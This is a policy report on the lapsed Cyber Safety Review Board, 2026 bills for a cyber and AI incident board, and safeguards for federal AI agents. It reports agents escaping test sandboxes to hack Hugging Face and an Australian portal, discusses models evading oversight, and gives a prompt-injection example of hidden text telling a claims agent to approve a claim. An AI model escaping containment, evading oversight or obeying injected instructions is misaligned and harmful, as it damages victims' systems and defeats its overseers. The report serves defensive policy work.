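DHS dismissed the CSRB's members on 20 January 2025, the first day of President Donald Trump's second term. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* describes a memo in which the acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of several advisory committees, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources." The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked campaign that broke into US telecommunications networks. In a letter included in *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025), four Democratic senators wrote that the dismissal had "effectively terminated" that review.

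In March 2025, Rep. Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican who then chaired the House cybersecurity subcommittee, asked DHS to examine the board's structure before appointing new members. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairman Garbarino Urges Trump Administration to Examine Cyber Safety Review Board’s Efficacy* (2025) quotes the request and notes that the department's deputy secretary had indicated the board might return. In May, the four Democrats asked DHS to restore the board immediately.

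Neither request produced a new board. Hanson reported in November 2026 that the seats were still empty and that DHS had announced no new members. That left the companies and agencies behind that month's outages to investigate themselves, except where Congress asked questions.

Republican Morgan Luttrell of Texas and Democrat Ritchie Torres of New York introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in the House on 17 November. It would create a successor board, the National Cyber and AI Investigations Board, within CISA. The act's subject, date and bipartisan sponsorship suggest that it is the review board bill reported in the news the next day.

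### Criticisms of the CSRB

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held a hearing on the CSRB on 17 January 2024, when the board had finished two reviews and was working on the Microsoft case. The transcript is *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). The witnesses were Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company serving small businesses; John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for large technology companies; and Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank. All three thought a board could be useful but wanted changes.

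Wheeler objected most strongly to the part-time members. If the NTSB worked like the CSRB, she said, the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta Air Lines executive would investigate crashes. Members with other jobs lacked the time to investigate thoroughly and the freedom to criticize their employers or rivals. Garbarino later added that companies might refuse to share information with a board that included their competitors.

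Herr replied that a board whose members had no possible conflicts of interest would know too little about the systems it investigated. He proposed a core of full-time members, with outside experts who would step aside for a substitute when a case involved their own interests. Miller said the companies in his trade group were divided, since some valued what security firms could see of attacks around the world.

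The NTSB's party system answers most of this objection better, because industry experts contribute what they know without voting on the findings. However, it doesn't fully answer Garbarino's concern. The NTSB may show one company's confidential information to others in the investigation, and the same practice could make software companies reluctant to talk.

Miller and Garbarino also criticized the choice of cases. Miller said the trade group's members saw Log4j as an obvious subject but questioned the Lapsus$ review, which covered a criminal group instead of a single incident and repeated familiar advice. Garbarino pointed out that the board never reviewed the SolarWinds break-in, although Biden had directed it to. The four Democratic senators listed SolarWinds among the board's reviews, apparently by mistake.

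Herr agreed that the board should study incidents and leave criminal groups to other bodies. He proposed public criteria for choosing cases and wanted the board to apply them independently. Some discretion is useful, because investigators can learn more from a small failure than from a large one. But the officials who assigned cases to the CSRB included the heads of DHS and CISA, who could have kept it from investigating their own agencies' mistakes. Published criteria would at least have made such an omission visible.

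In discussing voluntary cooperation, Wheeler recalled a lawyer telling her to "shut up" while she was responding to an incident. She said the real answers were often about three layers deeper than what the board seemed to be getting. She still opposed subpoena power for the board as it stood, because members from industry could use it against competitors. She would give it only to an independent board.

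Miller warned that subpoenas would damage CISA's cooperative relationship with companies, and called them premature while the agency was still writing its incident reporting rules. Herr replied that the required reports were like labels on folders, while an investigation would supply the contents. Herr has the better argument. A company that reports an incident within 72 hours often doesn't yet know the cause, so its report can't replace an investigation.

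The Microsoft review, which came out three months after the hearing, showed that a board without subpoena power could produce a severe report on a powerful company. But it is only one case, and Microsoft had strong reasons to cooperate because it sells a great deal to the federal government. A company with fewer government customers might have refused, and the CSRB could have done little about it.

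Miller also wanted the law to keep everything that companies gave the board out of lawsuits, regulatory proceedings and public records requests. That goes well beyond the NTSB's protection, which leaves underlying facts available to courts. Miller's broader protection would encourage companies to share more, but if badly drafted, it could let a company shield an embarrassing document by giving it to the board. Congress could avoid this by protecting the board's copy and leaving courts free to demand the original from the company.

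Wheeler also criticized the first two reports for giving advice that security specialists already knew, which she summarized as telling people to "patch stuff" and use stronger logins. She joked that if the CSRB had investigated a plane crash, it would have reported that the pilot flew into the ground and should not do so again. She wanted a step-by-step account of where an organization's processes had failed. The Microsoft report came much closer to this, probably in part because it examined one intrusion at one company.

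### How far the aviation comparison holds

Supporters of a software review board often point to aviation. Software failures differ from plane crashes, though some of the differences are smaller than they appear. Crashes seem to be rare and public and to leave a lot of physical evidence, while software fails constantly, often out of sight, and the company that had the failure usually owns the records.

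The NTSB investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year, mostly involving small private aircraft, plus about 60 accidents in other kinds of transportation. It manages this caseload by giving most cases limited attention. Downdetector reports slightly more than one large outage a week, or about 57 a year, so a board could briefly examine every outage of that size and study a few in depth. Break-ins are far more common, so a board that covered them would need stricter criteria for choosing cases.

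A stronger objection is that a company can conceal a break-in or describe an outage as maintenance, while an airline cannot hide a crash. A board that learned of failures only from the news would mostly study services with many customers and miss failures at hospitals, at utilities and on classified networks. Mandatory reports to CISA could narrow this gap for critical infrastructure if the board could read them.

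The difference in evidence between the NTSB and the CSRB comes more from the law than from the physical nature of crashes. Airlines own their maintenance records, just as banks own their server logs, but crash investigators can rely on those records because the law requires operators to preserve them and gives the NTSB access. The NTSB can also fail to explain an accident when no recorder was required. After a streetcar passed a double-red signal and derailed near Boston in 2024, the agency could not establish why the operator had failed to stop, because the car had no cameras. The CSRB faced a similar gap in the Microsoft case, where the company lacked logs that might have shown how the hackers took the key.

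Investigators can fence off aircraft wreckage for weeks, but a bank has to restore its payment system within hours, and restarting or repairing a machine can erase the evidence of what went wrong. Software evidence is easier to preserve in some ways, because engineers can copy logs and program code exactly, and sometimes reproduce a failure on a test system, without delaying the repair. A rule to save certain records before restarting a system would provide some of the protection that wreckage rules provide in aviation.

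A larger difference between crashes and intrusions is that every intrusion is a crime. The NTSB does not investigate criminal acts, and if a crash turns out to be deliberate, the FBI or local police take over. A board reviewing an intrusion has to work around police and intelligence agencies and risks publishing details that help the next attacker. Wheeler wanted to keep classified information out of the board's work so that it could publish freely. Sen. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, doubted that a board could understand attacks on national defense without that information. An accidental outage raises far fewer of these problems, so the NTSB's method fits outages better than the intrusions that the CSRB spent most of its time on.

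Most of the NTSB's aviation recommendations also have one obvious recipient, the FAA, which must consider them and can make changes compulsory across the industry. No agency has comparable authority over software, and a single report may need to reach software makers, cloud providers and thousands of customers. Herr suggested requiring two or three important federal agencies to respond formally to the board's reports. That would cover the government's own systems, but private companies could still ignore the advice.

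## How to set up a board for cyber and AI incidents

Two bills introduced in the autumn of 2026 would give a review board the basis in law that the CSRB lacked. The ROOT CAUSE Act would place its board within CISA. According to the act's official title, which Hanson quotes, the board would "determine root causes and develop recommendations to prevent similar incidents." Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act would create an independent board concerned mainly with hacking by AI agents.

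News coverage of the ROOT CAUSE Act gives little beyond the bill's title, its sponsors and the board's place within CISA, while Johnson describes Markey's bill in some detail. "Not reported" in the table means that the coverage mentions no such provision, though the bill may still contain one.

| Choice | ROOT CAUSE Act (November) | Markey's bill (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Within CISA | Independent, coordinating with the secretary of commerce |
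| Members | Not reported | Five, confirmed by the Senate for five-year terms, at most three from one party |
| Trigger | Cyber and AI "incidents," definition not reported | Hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and near misses |
| Evidence | Not reported | Subpoenas |
| Secrets | Not reported | Not reported |
| Fault | Finds root causes, rule on liability not reported | Assigns no legal fault or liability |
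| Recommendations | Yes, duty to respond not reported | Duty to respond not reported |

### The AI incidents behind the proposals

AI companies test how well new models can hack, usually in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the model away from real systems. In 2026, agents from several companies reached real systems anyway.

OpenAI disclosed the best-known case in July. Two of its models escaped a test environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, Nextgov/FCW reported. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and said it would continue reviewing it with Hugging Face, so the developer whose models broke in was one of the two investigators. The July coverage gives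 the date of OpenAI's disclosure but not when the break-in happened or when Hugging Face learned of it.

In June, OpenAI's agents had also breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the Australian government's social services agency. OpenAI did not confirm this publicly until 23 September.

Less information is available about the other developers' incidents. In September, Johnson listed Anthropic and Meta among the companies whose models had carried out recent hacks. In December, Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, added Google and wrote that all the hacks had happened in the previous six months. Neither article dates the Anthropic and Meta incidents or reports when the victims learned of them. The December article also reports that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic hacked Hugging Face, whereas the July accounts mention only OpenAI's.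 Anthropic's involvement could have become known later, or the December article could be wrong. A board could settle such questions by publishing a list of incidents, with dates, victims and notification times, long before it finished a full investigation.

For now, developers largely control what the public learns. They give outside evaluators such as METR and Redwood Research limited access and set its scope, terms and duration. METR is among those who have said that companies contributed to the hacks by deliberately lowering their technical guardrails during tests. This can be justified, because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But once the model's own restraints are off, only the sandbox and the people monitoring it can prevent harm, and the developer has an interest in how an investigation describes the performance of both.

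### Members and who can remove them

Markey's board copies the NTSB's membership rules almost exactly. The president would appoint the five members, and technical staff, including engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts, would presumably do most of the investigating. If the law also barred outside jobs, executives could no longer review their competitors, as they did on the CSRB. The new board would take longer to start, since the Senate can take months to confirm a nominee, but Congress could let career staff collect evidence in the meantime.

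A fixed term doesn't guarantee that a member will serve all of it. The NTSB's statute allows the president to remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, yet President Trump removed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before Brown's term ended. Since 2020, the Supreme Court has also narrowed Congress's power to restrict such removals. Even so, a board created by statute would be harder to abolish than the CSRB. A president could dismiss the members, but the law would still require a board, and senators would have to consider the replacements.

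Placing the board within CISA, as the ROOT CAUSE Act would, is practical because CISA already has secure offices, technical specialists and contacts at the companies involved. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) proposed a similar arrangement, in which the homeland security secretary would establish the board inside the department, in consultation with the attorney general.

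CISA will sometimes contribute to the failures that a board inside it would investigate. Suppose CISA orders agencies to fix a flaw within three days, and one agency's hurried patch interrupts its benefit payments. The board would have to decide whether CISA had set an unreasonable deadline. Congress moved the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation to avoid this kind of conflict. The ROOT CAUSE Act could reduce it by giving the board its own budget, its own staff and the right to publish without the CISA director's approval. Whether the act includes any of these protections matters more than where it places the board.

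Agency heads could also choose the members directly. A July 2026 draft from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST, with the NIST director, the commerce secretary and the CISA director among those selecting members. Agency heads could fill the seats in weeks and pick specialists, but they could also pick people unlikely to embarrass them. That would be a much bigger problem for a board that may have to investigate those agencies than for one that studies AI risks.

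Herr (2024) wrote in testimony for the Senate's hearing on the CSRB that the first American body for investigating civil aviation accidents dates from the 1920s. The present one emerged only in the 1970s, after serious fights over its membership, size and independence. Congress can therefore expect to revise whatever it creates. But protection against dismissal should not wait for a later revision, because DHS needed only a memo to dismiss all the CSRB's members.

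### Events that trigger a review

The board Markey proposes would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. It would also examine near misses, weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight.

Limiting the board to cases involving AI agents would be hard to apply at the start of an investigation, because a company that finds an intruder in its network often can't tell whether a person, an agent or a person using an agent is responsible. The board should be able to open a case on a reasonable suspicion that an agent was involved. If it had to establish the agent's role first, someone else would have to do the early work, when the evidence is freshest.

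The limit on victims is a bigger problem. Federal law reserves the term "critical infrastructure" for systems so vital to the United States that losing them would debilitate security, the economy or public health. Hugging Face might qualify because information technology is a recognized sector, but its lawyers or OpenAI's could argue otherwise. An Australian statistics portal almost certainly would not qualify. Unless the bill's definitions are unusually broad, its main trigger could miss both of the year's best-documented agent incidents. Congress could fix this by covering any incident in which an American developer's agent gains unauthorized access to an outside system, wherever the victim is.

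Near misses are worth including because the board can learn from them without anyone having been harmed. The bill, as Johnson quotes it, describes them as hacks that were "narrowly averted," which leaves much to judgment. In testing, an agent may try to leave its sandbox hundreds of times and fail each time because the sandbox works as intended. To exclude such attempts, a workable rule might count an event as a near miss only when at least one safeguard failed and a single remaining safeguard, or luck, prevented the harm. An agent that got out of its sandbox and stopped because an engineer happened to be looking at the screen would qualify.

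The law also has to give someone the power to open a case. The CSRB depended on senior officials to assign its reviews, and even a broad definition of an incident will achieve little if the same officials can decline to use it. The board could choose its own cases, and Congress could require it to review the most serious events and to publish a reason whenever it passes one over.

### How the board would learn of cases

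Outsiders can easily miss break-ins by a developer's own agents, so a board would need someone to report them. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced on 25 June, would require developers to report them. Developers would have to notify the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering certain incidents, and the department would have to inform Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026).

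The reportable incidents include:

- a model's attempts to evade human oversight, bypass safeguards or undermine its operator's control
- unauthorized access to model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves
- incidents involving potential chemical, biological, nuclear, cybersecurity or other threats to public safety.

Many of the near misses the board reviews would be attempts to evade oversight. If human hackers stole model weights, the theft would fall outside Markey's main trigger but probably within the ROOT CAUSE Act's, since it would be an ordinary cyber incident at an AI company.

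As PYMNTS describes the act, the reports would go only to Commerce and Congress. Markey's board would already coordinate with the commerce secretary, so forwarding the reports to it would be simple. The ROOT CAUSE board would sit in a different department, so Congress would need to require Commerce to share the reports with it. Either bill could provide for the sharing in one sentence.

The act has weaknesses as a source of cases. The seven days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring can go months without reporting one and still comply. The developer also makes the first judgment about whether an incident is reportable. A report to Commerce helps the victim only if Commerce or the developer passes on the warning. Congress could separately require the developer to notify the owner of the affected system, perhaps within 72 hours.

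Other bills would open more reporting channels. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from the office of Rep. Deborah Ross, describes a voluntary program for developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their models. It could help engineers fix flaws before anyone exploits them, but a developer embarrassed by a break-in could stay out. The FRONTIER AI Act, from Reps. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, has a confidential channel open to the public as well as developers, so a victim or an employee could report what a developer had not. However, *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill leaves out whistleblower protections that were in an earlier draft. Employees are the most likely to know about a concealed incident, and without those protections they would risk their jobs by reporting it.

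### Compelling and preserving evidence

Markey's board could issue subpoenas. If the ROOT CAUSE board could too, housing it within CISA would revive the objection that subpoenas damage the agency's cooperation with companies. A company might hesitate to call CISA for help during an attack if the same agency could demand its internal messages a month later. Markey's structure avoids most of this problem by keeping the investigators separate from the people who help companies during attacks.

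Investigators of an agent incident could start with the human decisions behind it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, argued at a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December that the Hugging Face breach and others like it "trace back to human decisions." People had designed the sandboxes, issued the agents' credentials, set their objectives and supervised the tests. Each of those decisions leaves records. Investigators could compare the sandbox's design with how engineers configured it, list every account and password available to the agent, read its instructions, and check which alerts went off and who saw them. They would also want the log of the agent's actions and any record of its reasoning.

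Many organizations erase routine logs after 30 or 90 days to save space, and a subpoena can't recover them. A duty to preserve evidence therefore has to begin when the developer discovers the incident, well before the board contacts anyone. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Lieu and Moran in July, would require companies to preserve forensic records as well as report incidents. But it would apply only to companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally to models developed with at least $100 million in computing resources, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action*. That would probably cover the developers in this year's incidents, but a smaller company running a capable agent could still delete all its records.

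Preserving the exact version of the model is also worthwhile, because investigators can then rerun the test in a more secure sandbox and see whether the agent behaves the same way. A rerun won't recreate the incident perfectly, since these models choose partly at random and the outside systems will have changed. But if the agent attempts the same escape in 40 of 100 reruns, the developer will find it hard to argue that the original attempt was a fluke.

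### Protecting secrets

An investigation of an AI developer would involve commercial secrets, descriptions of unfixed flaws, personal data from the victim's systems and possibly classified intelligence. Publishing an unfixed flaw could help the next attacker. A rule that let companies mark everything "confidential" would treat an embarrassing email like an unfixed flaw, although publishing the email would harm only the person who wrote it.

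The board could write two reports. The public one would explain which safeguard failed, why, and who might have noticed. A restricted annex for affected companies and security agencies would explain the technical route, and the board could release parts of it once the system owners had fixed the flaws. For example, the public report could say that nobody had checked a particular gateway since spring without explaining how an agent got through it.

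The board also needs to keep its own stored data secure. An office holding attack logs from every leading AI developer would interest foreign intelligence services, and a leak at DHS in October 2026 exposed employees' contact details and sensitive job information. Model weights are especially valuable because a thief could use them to run the model. Investigators should examine the weights on the developer's premises and never take a copy away, even though this makes the board somewhat dependent on the company it is investigating.

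### Finding causes without assigning liability

Markey's board would operate "without assigning legal fault or liability" and independently of regulators' enforcement actions. The ROOT CAUSE Act's title refers to causes, which is compatible with the same rule but doesn't show that the bill includes it.

The rule still allows blunt findings, such as "The company gave the agent a working password to a live system," which states a cause. "The company was negligent" is a legal conclusion, which a court can reach after hearing both sides. The plural in "root causes" also helps, because several faults can combine, as they did in Microsoft's November outage.

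Separating the board from punishment would be harder for incidents involving AI agents than for plane crashes, because the criminal law is unsettled. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, requires a specific intent to access a computer without authorization. Johnson notes that in many of the reported cases, no human asked for or suggested a break-in. Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has suggested amending the law to make developers criminally liable for hacks by their agents.

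Such a change might make developers more careful. It would also make every agent's escape a possible crime, and employees who might face prosecution would have good reason to say nothing to a review board. If Congress wants both criminal liability and a review board, it should decide in advance who investigates first and whether prosecutors may use what witnesses tell the board. Civil liability would conflict less with the board's work. Chilson favored holding operators responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, and a court could do that using the original records, without the board's conclusions.

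### Publishing findings and getting a reply

The oldest objection to this sort of board is that it would be too slow. "The timelines alone would make a 'cyber NTSB' almost impossible," said Tatyana Bolton, a former CISA official, in R Street Institute's *Can NTSB-style oversight work for cybersecurity?*, which predates the CSRB's first review. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) acknowledges that investigations of complex failures can take years. The objection is stronger for AI because a developer may retire a model before a year-long review of it ends.

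The CSRB finished its reviews in five to eight months, which shows that Bolton was too pessimistic, at least about a part-time board with a few cases. Replacing models also matters less than it appears to, because sandboxes, passwords, alerts and notification procedures stay in use when a developer changes models. A recommendation about them will usually apply to the next model too, while lessons about one model's behavior will go out of date much sooner. A board could publish a short factual account within about a month, issue urgent warnings whenever it found something dangerous, and leave the analysis of causes for the final report.

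None of the coverage mentions a duty to respond to the board's recommendations. The NTSB's law is a modest model. It requires the transportation secretary to reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. A cyber and AI board could publish such replies beside each recommendation. This should work better for agent incidents than for outages. Only a handful of developers have models capable of the hacks reported this year, so the board could address each by name, and a refusal would be easy to notice. Recommendations on testing software updates might apply to thousands of companies, too many for the board to follow up with usefully.

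### The Services Australia breach, step by step

The dates in Johnson's account of the Services Australia breach show what a board could have added. OpenAI's agents breached the portal in June and the company learned of it in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI did not notify him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government email inbox.

Australia therefore received notice 72 to 101 days after the breach, depending on the day in June. OpenAI had known for 10 to 40 of those days. Most of the delay came before the company noticed the breach.

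OpenAI's report to Commerce would have been due between 8 August and 7 September if Moran's act and a board with subpoena power had both been in force, the breach had counted as reportable, and the board's jurisdiction had covered a foreign victim.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What the board could have done |
|---|---|---|
| June | The agents breached the portal | Nothing, because nobody had reported it |
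| August | OpenAI learned of the breach | Receive the report within seven days, order OpenAI to keep its records and check that it had warned Australia |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed the government | Compare OpenAI's logs with the portal's |
| 23 September | OpenAI confirmed the breach publicly | Publish a short factual account |

In the first days, the board would have wanted to know whether the agents still had access, what data they had reached and whether the same test had touched other systems. It could have learned much of this from OpenAI's logs without Australia's help. It would also have needed the portal's logs as a check, since an agent's own record may be incomplete. An American subpoena can't compel a foreign government, but Australia would have had strong reasons to cooperate. An early start would have mattered because, by 10 September, any log that the portal's operators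 kept for only 30 days would no longer have covered June.

Over the following weeks, investigators could have asked about the decisions behind the breach: what task OpenAI had given the agents, whether the agents were supposed to have internet access, and whether anyone had approved testing against live systems. The most useful question would probably have been why OpenAI took until August to find out. An alert may have gone off in June without anyone reading it, which would call for better staffing, or there may have been no alert at all, which would call for new monitoring. Other developers could then check immediately whether they had the same gap.

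The board could also have found out why the warning went to a general inbox. OpenAI may not have known whom to contact, in which case governments could publish an address for such notices and staff it around the clock. If lawyers or executives had delayed the message, a published address would not fix the problem. The company's internal messages would show which explanation was right, although OpenAI could probably withhold its lawyers' advice.

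A full report would have appeared between January and May 2027 at the CSRB's pace, or in August 2027 at the earliest if it took the NTSB's usual 12 to 24 months. Nearly all the practical benefit to the victim would have come earlier, from a warning that arrived between three days and about a month sooner, provided that someone passed on the report to Commerce at once. No board could have shortened the weeks or months in which OpenAI itself didn't know.

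### Whether ordinary outages would qualify

The November outages would fall outside Markey's main trigger, because no one has shown that an AI agent hacked anything. Moran's act wouldn't produce a report on them either, because it concerns developers' models.

Whether the ROOT CAUSE Act covers accidental outages depends on how it defines an incident. The Homeland Security Act's definition requires someone to act without lawful authority, so using it would exclude most accidental outages. According to Hanson, the broader definition in the 2016 presidential directive behind the CSRB's charter also covers accidents that put a system out of service, if they are likely to do real damage to the country's security, its economy or the public's trust. The FAA's ground stop and Microsoft's day-long email outage would both meet that test, but a sign-in problem at Marriott probably would not.

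The table applies each trigger to the November failures and to two kinds of agent incident. In the middle case, a bank gives an agent a valid account and the agent makes a bad change.

| Trigger | Microsoft and FAA outages | Authorized agent breaks a bank's payment system | Agent hacks a federal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey's bill | No | Probably not | Yes |
| ROOT CAUSE Act with the Homeland Security Act's definition | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
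| ROOT CAUSE Act with the 2016 directive's definition | Yes | Yes, if the harm is serious | Yes, if the harm is serious |
| Moran's act (reporting only) | No | Only if the agent evaded its controls or threatened public safety | Yes |

Drafters are most likely to overlook the middle case. The agent has permission to use the system, so nobody has hacked anything, but the failure is plainly about AI. Such mistakes will probably become more common as companies give agents more accounts. Many of the people who voted for a board for "cyber and AI incidents" would be disappointed if it couldn't examine them.

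Including outages would add work, and the operators of the failed systems sometimes investigate outages well. Within days, Microsoft gave specific causes in a preliminary report, which Hanson summarizes. It admitted that its load tests had missed a bug introduced in July, partly because they focused on weaker hardware. After its own failure, the FAA disabled the function involved on more than 60 other routers and paused further installations. A board would have had little to add to those immediate repairs.

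But the FAA is investigating alongside its contractor, L3Harris, and no federal agency has published an account that examines the November failures together. Lauren Zabierek, a former CISA official, told Hanson that "software doesn't have to be hacked to cause harm." *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* (Starks, 2026) reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, suggested on 17 November that attention to the wave of AI-discovered flaws might have overshadowed the need to withstand technical failures of every kind. If CISA's leaders see accidental failures as part of the agency's job, a board within CISA has no obvious reason to exclude them.

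Congress could control the workload with a threshold based on harm. For example, the board might consider any failure, whatever its cause, that interrupts a service of national importance for more than four hours. That would have included Microsoft's outage, which lasted about a day, and the FAA's, which lasted nearly five hours, but not United's, which lasted an hour and a half at most. Four hours is only an illustration, and a hospital network might need a shorter limit than an email service. The board would also need to be free to pick a few cases for full investigation.

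## How to deploy AI agents safely in federal agencies

An agency that gives an AI agent a valid account can prevent many of the failures a review board would otherwise investigate. To do so, it needs to list its agents, give each one a verifiable identity, make a person responsible for it, limit its permissions, and log and monitor its actions. It also needs to require human approval for serious actions, keep a way to stop the agent, and write all these duties into its contracts.

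The published description of the November proposal does not specify which of these steps agencies would have to take. DiMolfetta reported that lawmakers were proposing "safeguards for federal AI agents," which could mean all seven steps or just one. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Gottheimer and Lawler introduced in September, is much more specific.

To illustrate each step, suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a month. It sets up an agent that reads each application, checks the claimant's income against government records, asks for missing documents and drafts a decision.

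### Listing every agent

An employee might build an agent to sort documents, then move to another office while the agent keeps running with the access it had for the old job. A complete list of agents lets the agency find that agent before it does harm. Each entry should give the agent's purpose, supplier, model and version, the data and accounts it can reach, and a date by which someone must renew it or switch it off.

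There is no public count of the agents that federal agencies run. The largest figure is the 100,000 AI "agents" that Pentagon workers had made for unclassified networks, according to a 2026 headline displayed beside PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*. The headline itself put "agents" in quotation marks, and many of them may be chatbots that have saved instructions but cannot act on other systems.

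Civilian figures count uses of AI, such as translation or fraud screening, rather than agents, and one use could involve no agents or thousands. A headline beside PubKGroup's *Bill Would Require Public Firms to Disclose Board Cyber Expertise* reported that disclosed government AI use rose 70 percent in 2025, according to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The 2024 inventory had about 2,100 entries, so that growth implies about 3,600 in 2025.

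The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in July 2025 that uses of generative AI at 11 agencies had risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. A December 2023 GAO audit found incomplete or inaccurate entries in the AI inventories of 15 out of 20 agencies. Lists of agents will probably be worse, because an employee can create an agent in an afternoon.

An auditor can test a list by searching for agents independently. Network logs show which computers connect to AI companies' servers, and purchase records show which software includes agents. Suppose the benefits agency's list has 80 agents and the search finds 60, of which 48 are on the list. The list therefore covers 80 percent of what the search found. If it covers the same share of all agents, the total is about

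$$N \approx \frac{80 \times 60}{48} = 100$$

The list and the search together contain 92 different agents, so about eight are still missing. This method, which ecologists also use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, assumes that the two counts are independent, and they often won't be. Both counts may miss an agent inside a supplier's cloud service, for example, in which case the true total is higher than the estimate.

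### Identity and a responsible person

Many agents work through an employee's account, so the agent's actions appear in the records as the employee's. An investigator couldn't tell, for example, whether the employee or the agent had changed a claimant's address.

The claims agent should have its own account. The agency's sign-in system can issue it a short-lived credential naming the agent, its version and the official it works for. The claims database can then check that credential at every request. The credential is harder to fake than a name because forging it would require the agency's signing key. The theft of Microsoft's signing key in 2023 showed why an agency has to guard such keys and retire old ones.

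The responsible person should be a named official with the authority to pause the agent and the time to read its reports. An entry such as "the AI team" lets everyone assume that someone else is watching. To check both parts of this step, an auditor could pick 20 changes in the claims database, trace each to an agent and an official, and call the officials to ask whether they know they are responsible for the agent. The auditor could also compare the officials' names with the personnel office's list of departures to find agents whose official has left.

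Agents from outside the agency are harder to identify. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that Sens. Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds raised this problem in a letter to Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Several US banks have said they cannot tell whether the AI agents reaching customers' accounts are rogue or working for those customers. A benefits agency will have the same problem when claimants send their own agents to file applications. Its internal sign-in system can't be used to check whom those agents work for, so agencies, banks and software makers need a common way to verify each other's agents.

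### Limiting what the agent can do

The claims agent needs to read applications and income records and save draft decisions. It doesn't need to issue payments or change bank details, so its account shouldn't be able to.

The databases and payment system have to enforce these limits, because a model may fail to follow an instruction never to issue payments, and other text can override that instruction. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, a claimant could upload a pay slip with white text on a white background that tells the agent to approve the claim. Limited permissions would prevent the agent from paying the money, though not from writing a bad draft.

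Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. The programmer Simon Willison has warned about agents that can read material from strangers, access private data and send messages out. The claims agent can do all three, so an instruction hidden in something it reads could make it email one claimant's records to another. The agency could reduce this risk by letting the agent send only fixed letters, and only to the address on file.

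An auditor should test these limits rather than accept a written policy as proof of them. The auditor can use the agent's credential on a test copy of the system to try to make a payment, open an unrelated person's file and change a bank account. The system should refuse each attempt, whatever the model would have done. The auditor can also compare the agent's permissions with those it used in the past 90 days and ask why it still needs the unused ones.

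### Logging and monitoring

An agency that keeps only the agent's final decisions can't tell a reasonable mistake from a successful attack. For each claim, the agency should log what the agent read, which records it looked up, what it changed, which version of the model it used and who approved the result. The agent must not be able to edit the log. One common design adds to each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that if an entry is later changed, the code in the next entry no longer matches.

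Monitoring means that a person or another program checks the log while there is still time to act. A useful alarm for the claims agent would go off if it opened files outside its assigned cases or suddenly approved twice as many claims as usual. It also helps to compare the agent's reports with the log. If the agent marks a pay slip "verified" but never opened the file, its work is unreliable even if the claimant qualifies.

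An auditor can test the log by trying to reconstruct a finished claim without help from the staff who run the agent, and can test the monitoring by planting a harmless violation and timing the response. Many agencies may struggle with these tests because their logging was weak before they began using AI agents. GAO reported in December 2023 that 20 of 23 large agencies had missed federal deadlines for recording events on their networks.

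### Human approval for serious steps

An action needs approval in advance if it could seriously hurt someone or is hard to undo. In the benefits agency, such actions include denying a claim, ending payments and accusing a claimant of fraud. The agent can ask for a missing document without approval, since an unnecessary request does the claimant little harm.

Michigan's unemployment agency shows what can happen when a system acts without human approval. Between 2013 and 2015, its computer system accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, often with no employee involved. A state review later found no fraud in about 93 percent of the roughly 22,000 cases the system decided alone. The system followed fixed rules and wasn't an AI agent, but an agent with the same authority could repeat the failure. Involving employees only partly solved the problem, since many of the cases they handled were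 also wrong.

Approval protects people only if the reviewer could realistically say no. A reviewer who sees 200 correct drafts in a row will probably read the next one less carefully. The screen should show the evidence beside the draft, and the agency shouldn't set a quota that rewards fast approvals. An auditor can slip 50 drafts with known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. The auditor can also use timestamps to check how long approvals take. If reviewers approve most denials in ten seconds, they aren't really reviewing them.

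The staff time needed depends mainly on which actions require approval. If the agent drafts 2,000 denials a month and each takes 15 minutes to check, reviewing them takes 500 hours, or three to four full-time employees. Checking all 10,000 claims would take about 17 employees. The agency could review every denial and a random sample of approvals, with extra checks on large payments. Some wrongful payments would get through, but the agency can try to get money back more easily than a family can recover from an eviction after a wrongful denial.

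### Stopping the agent

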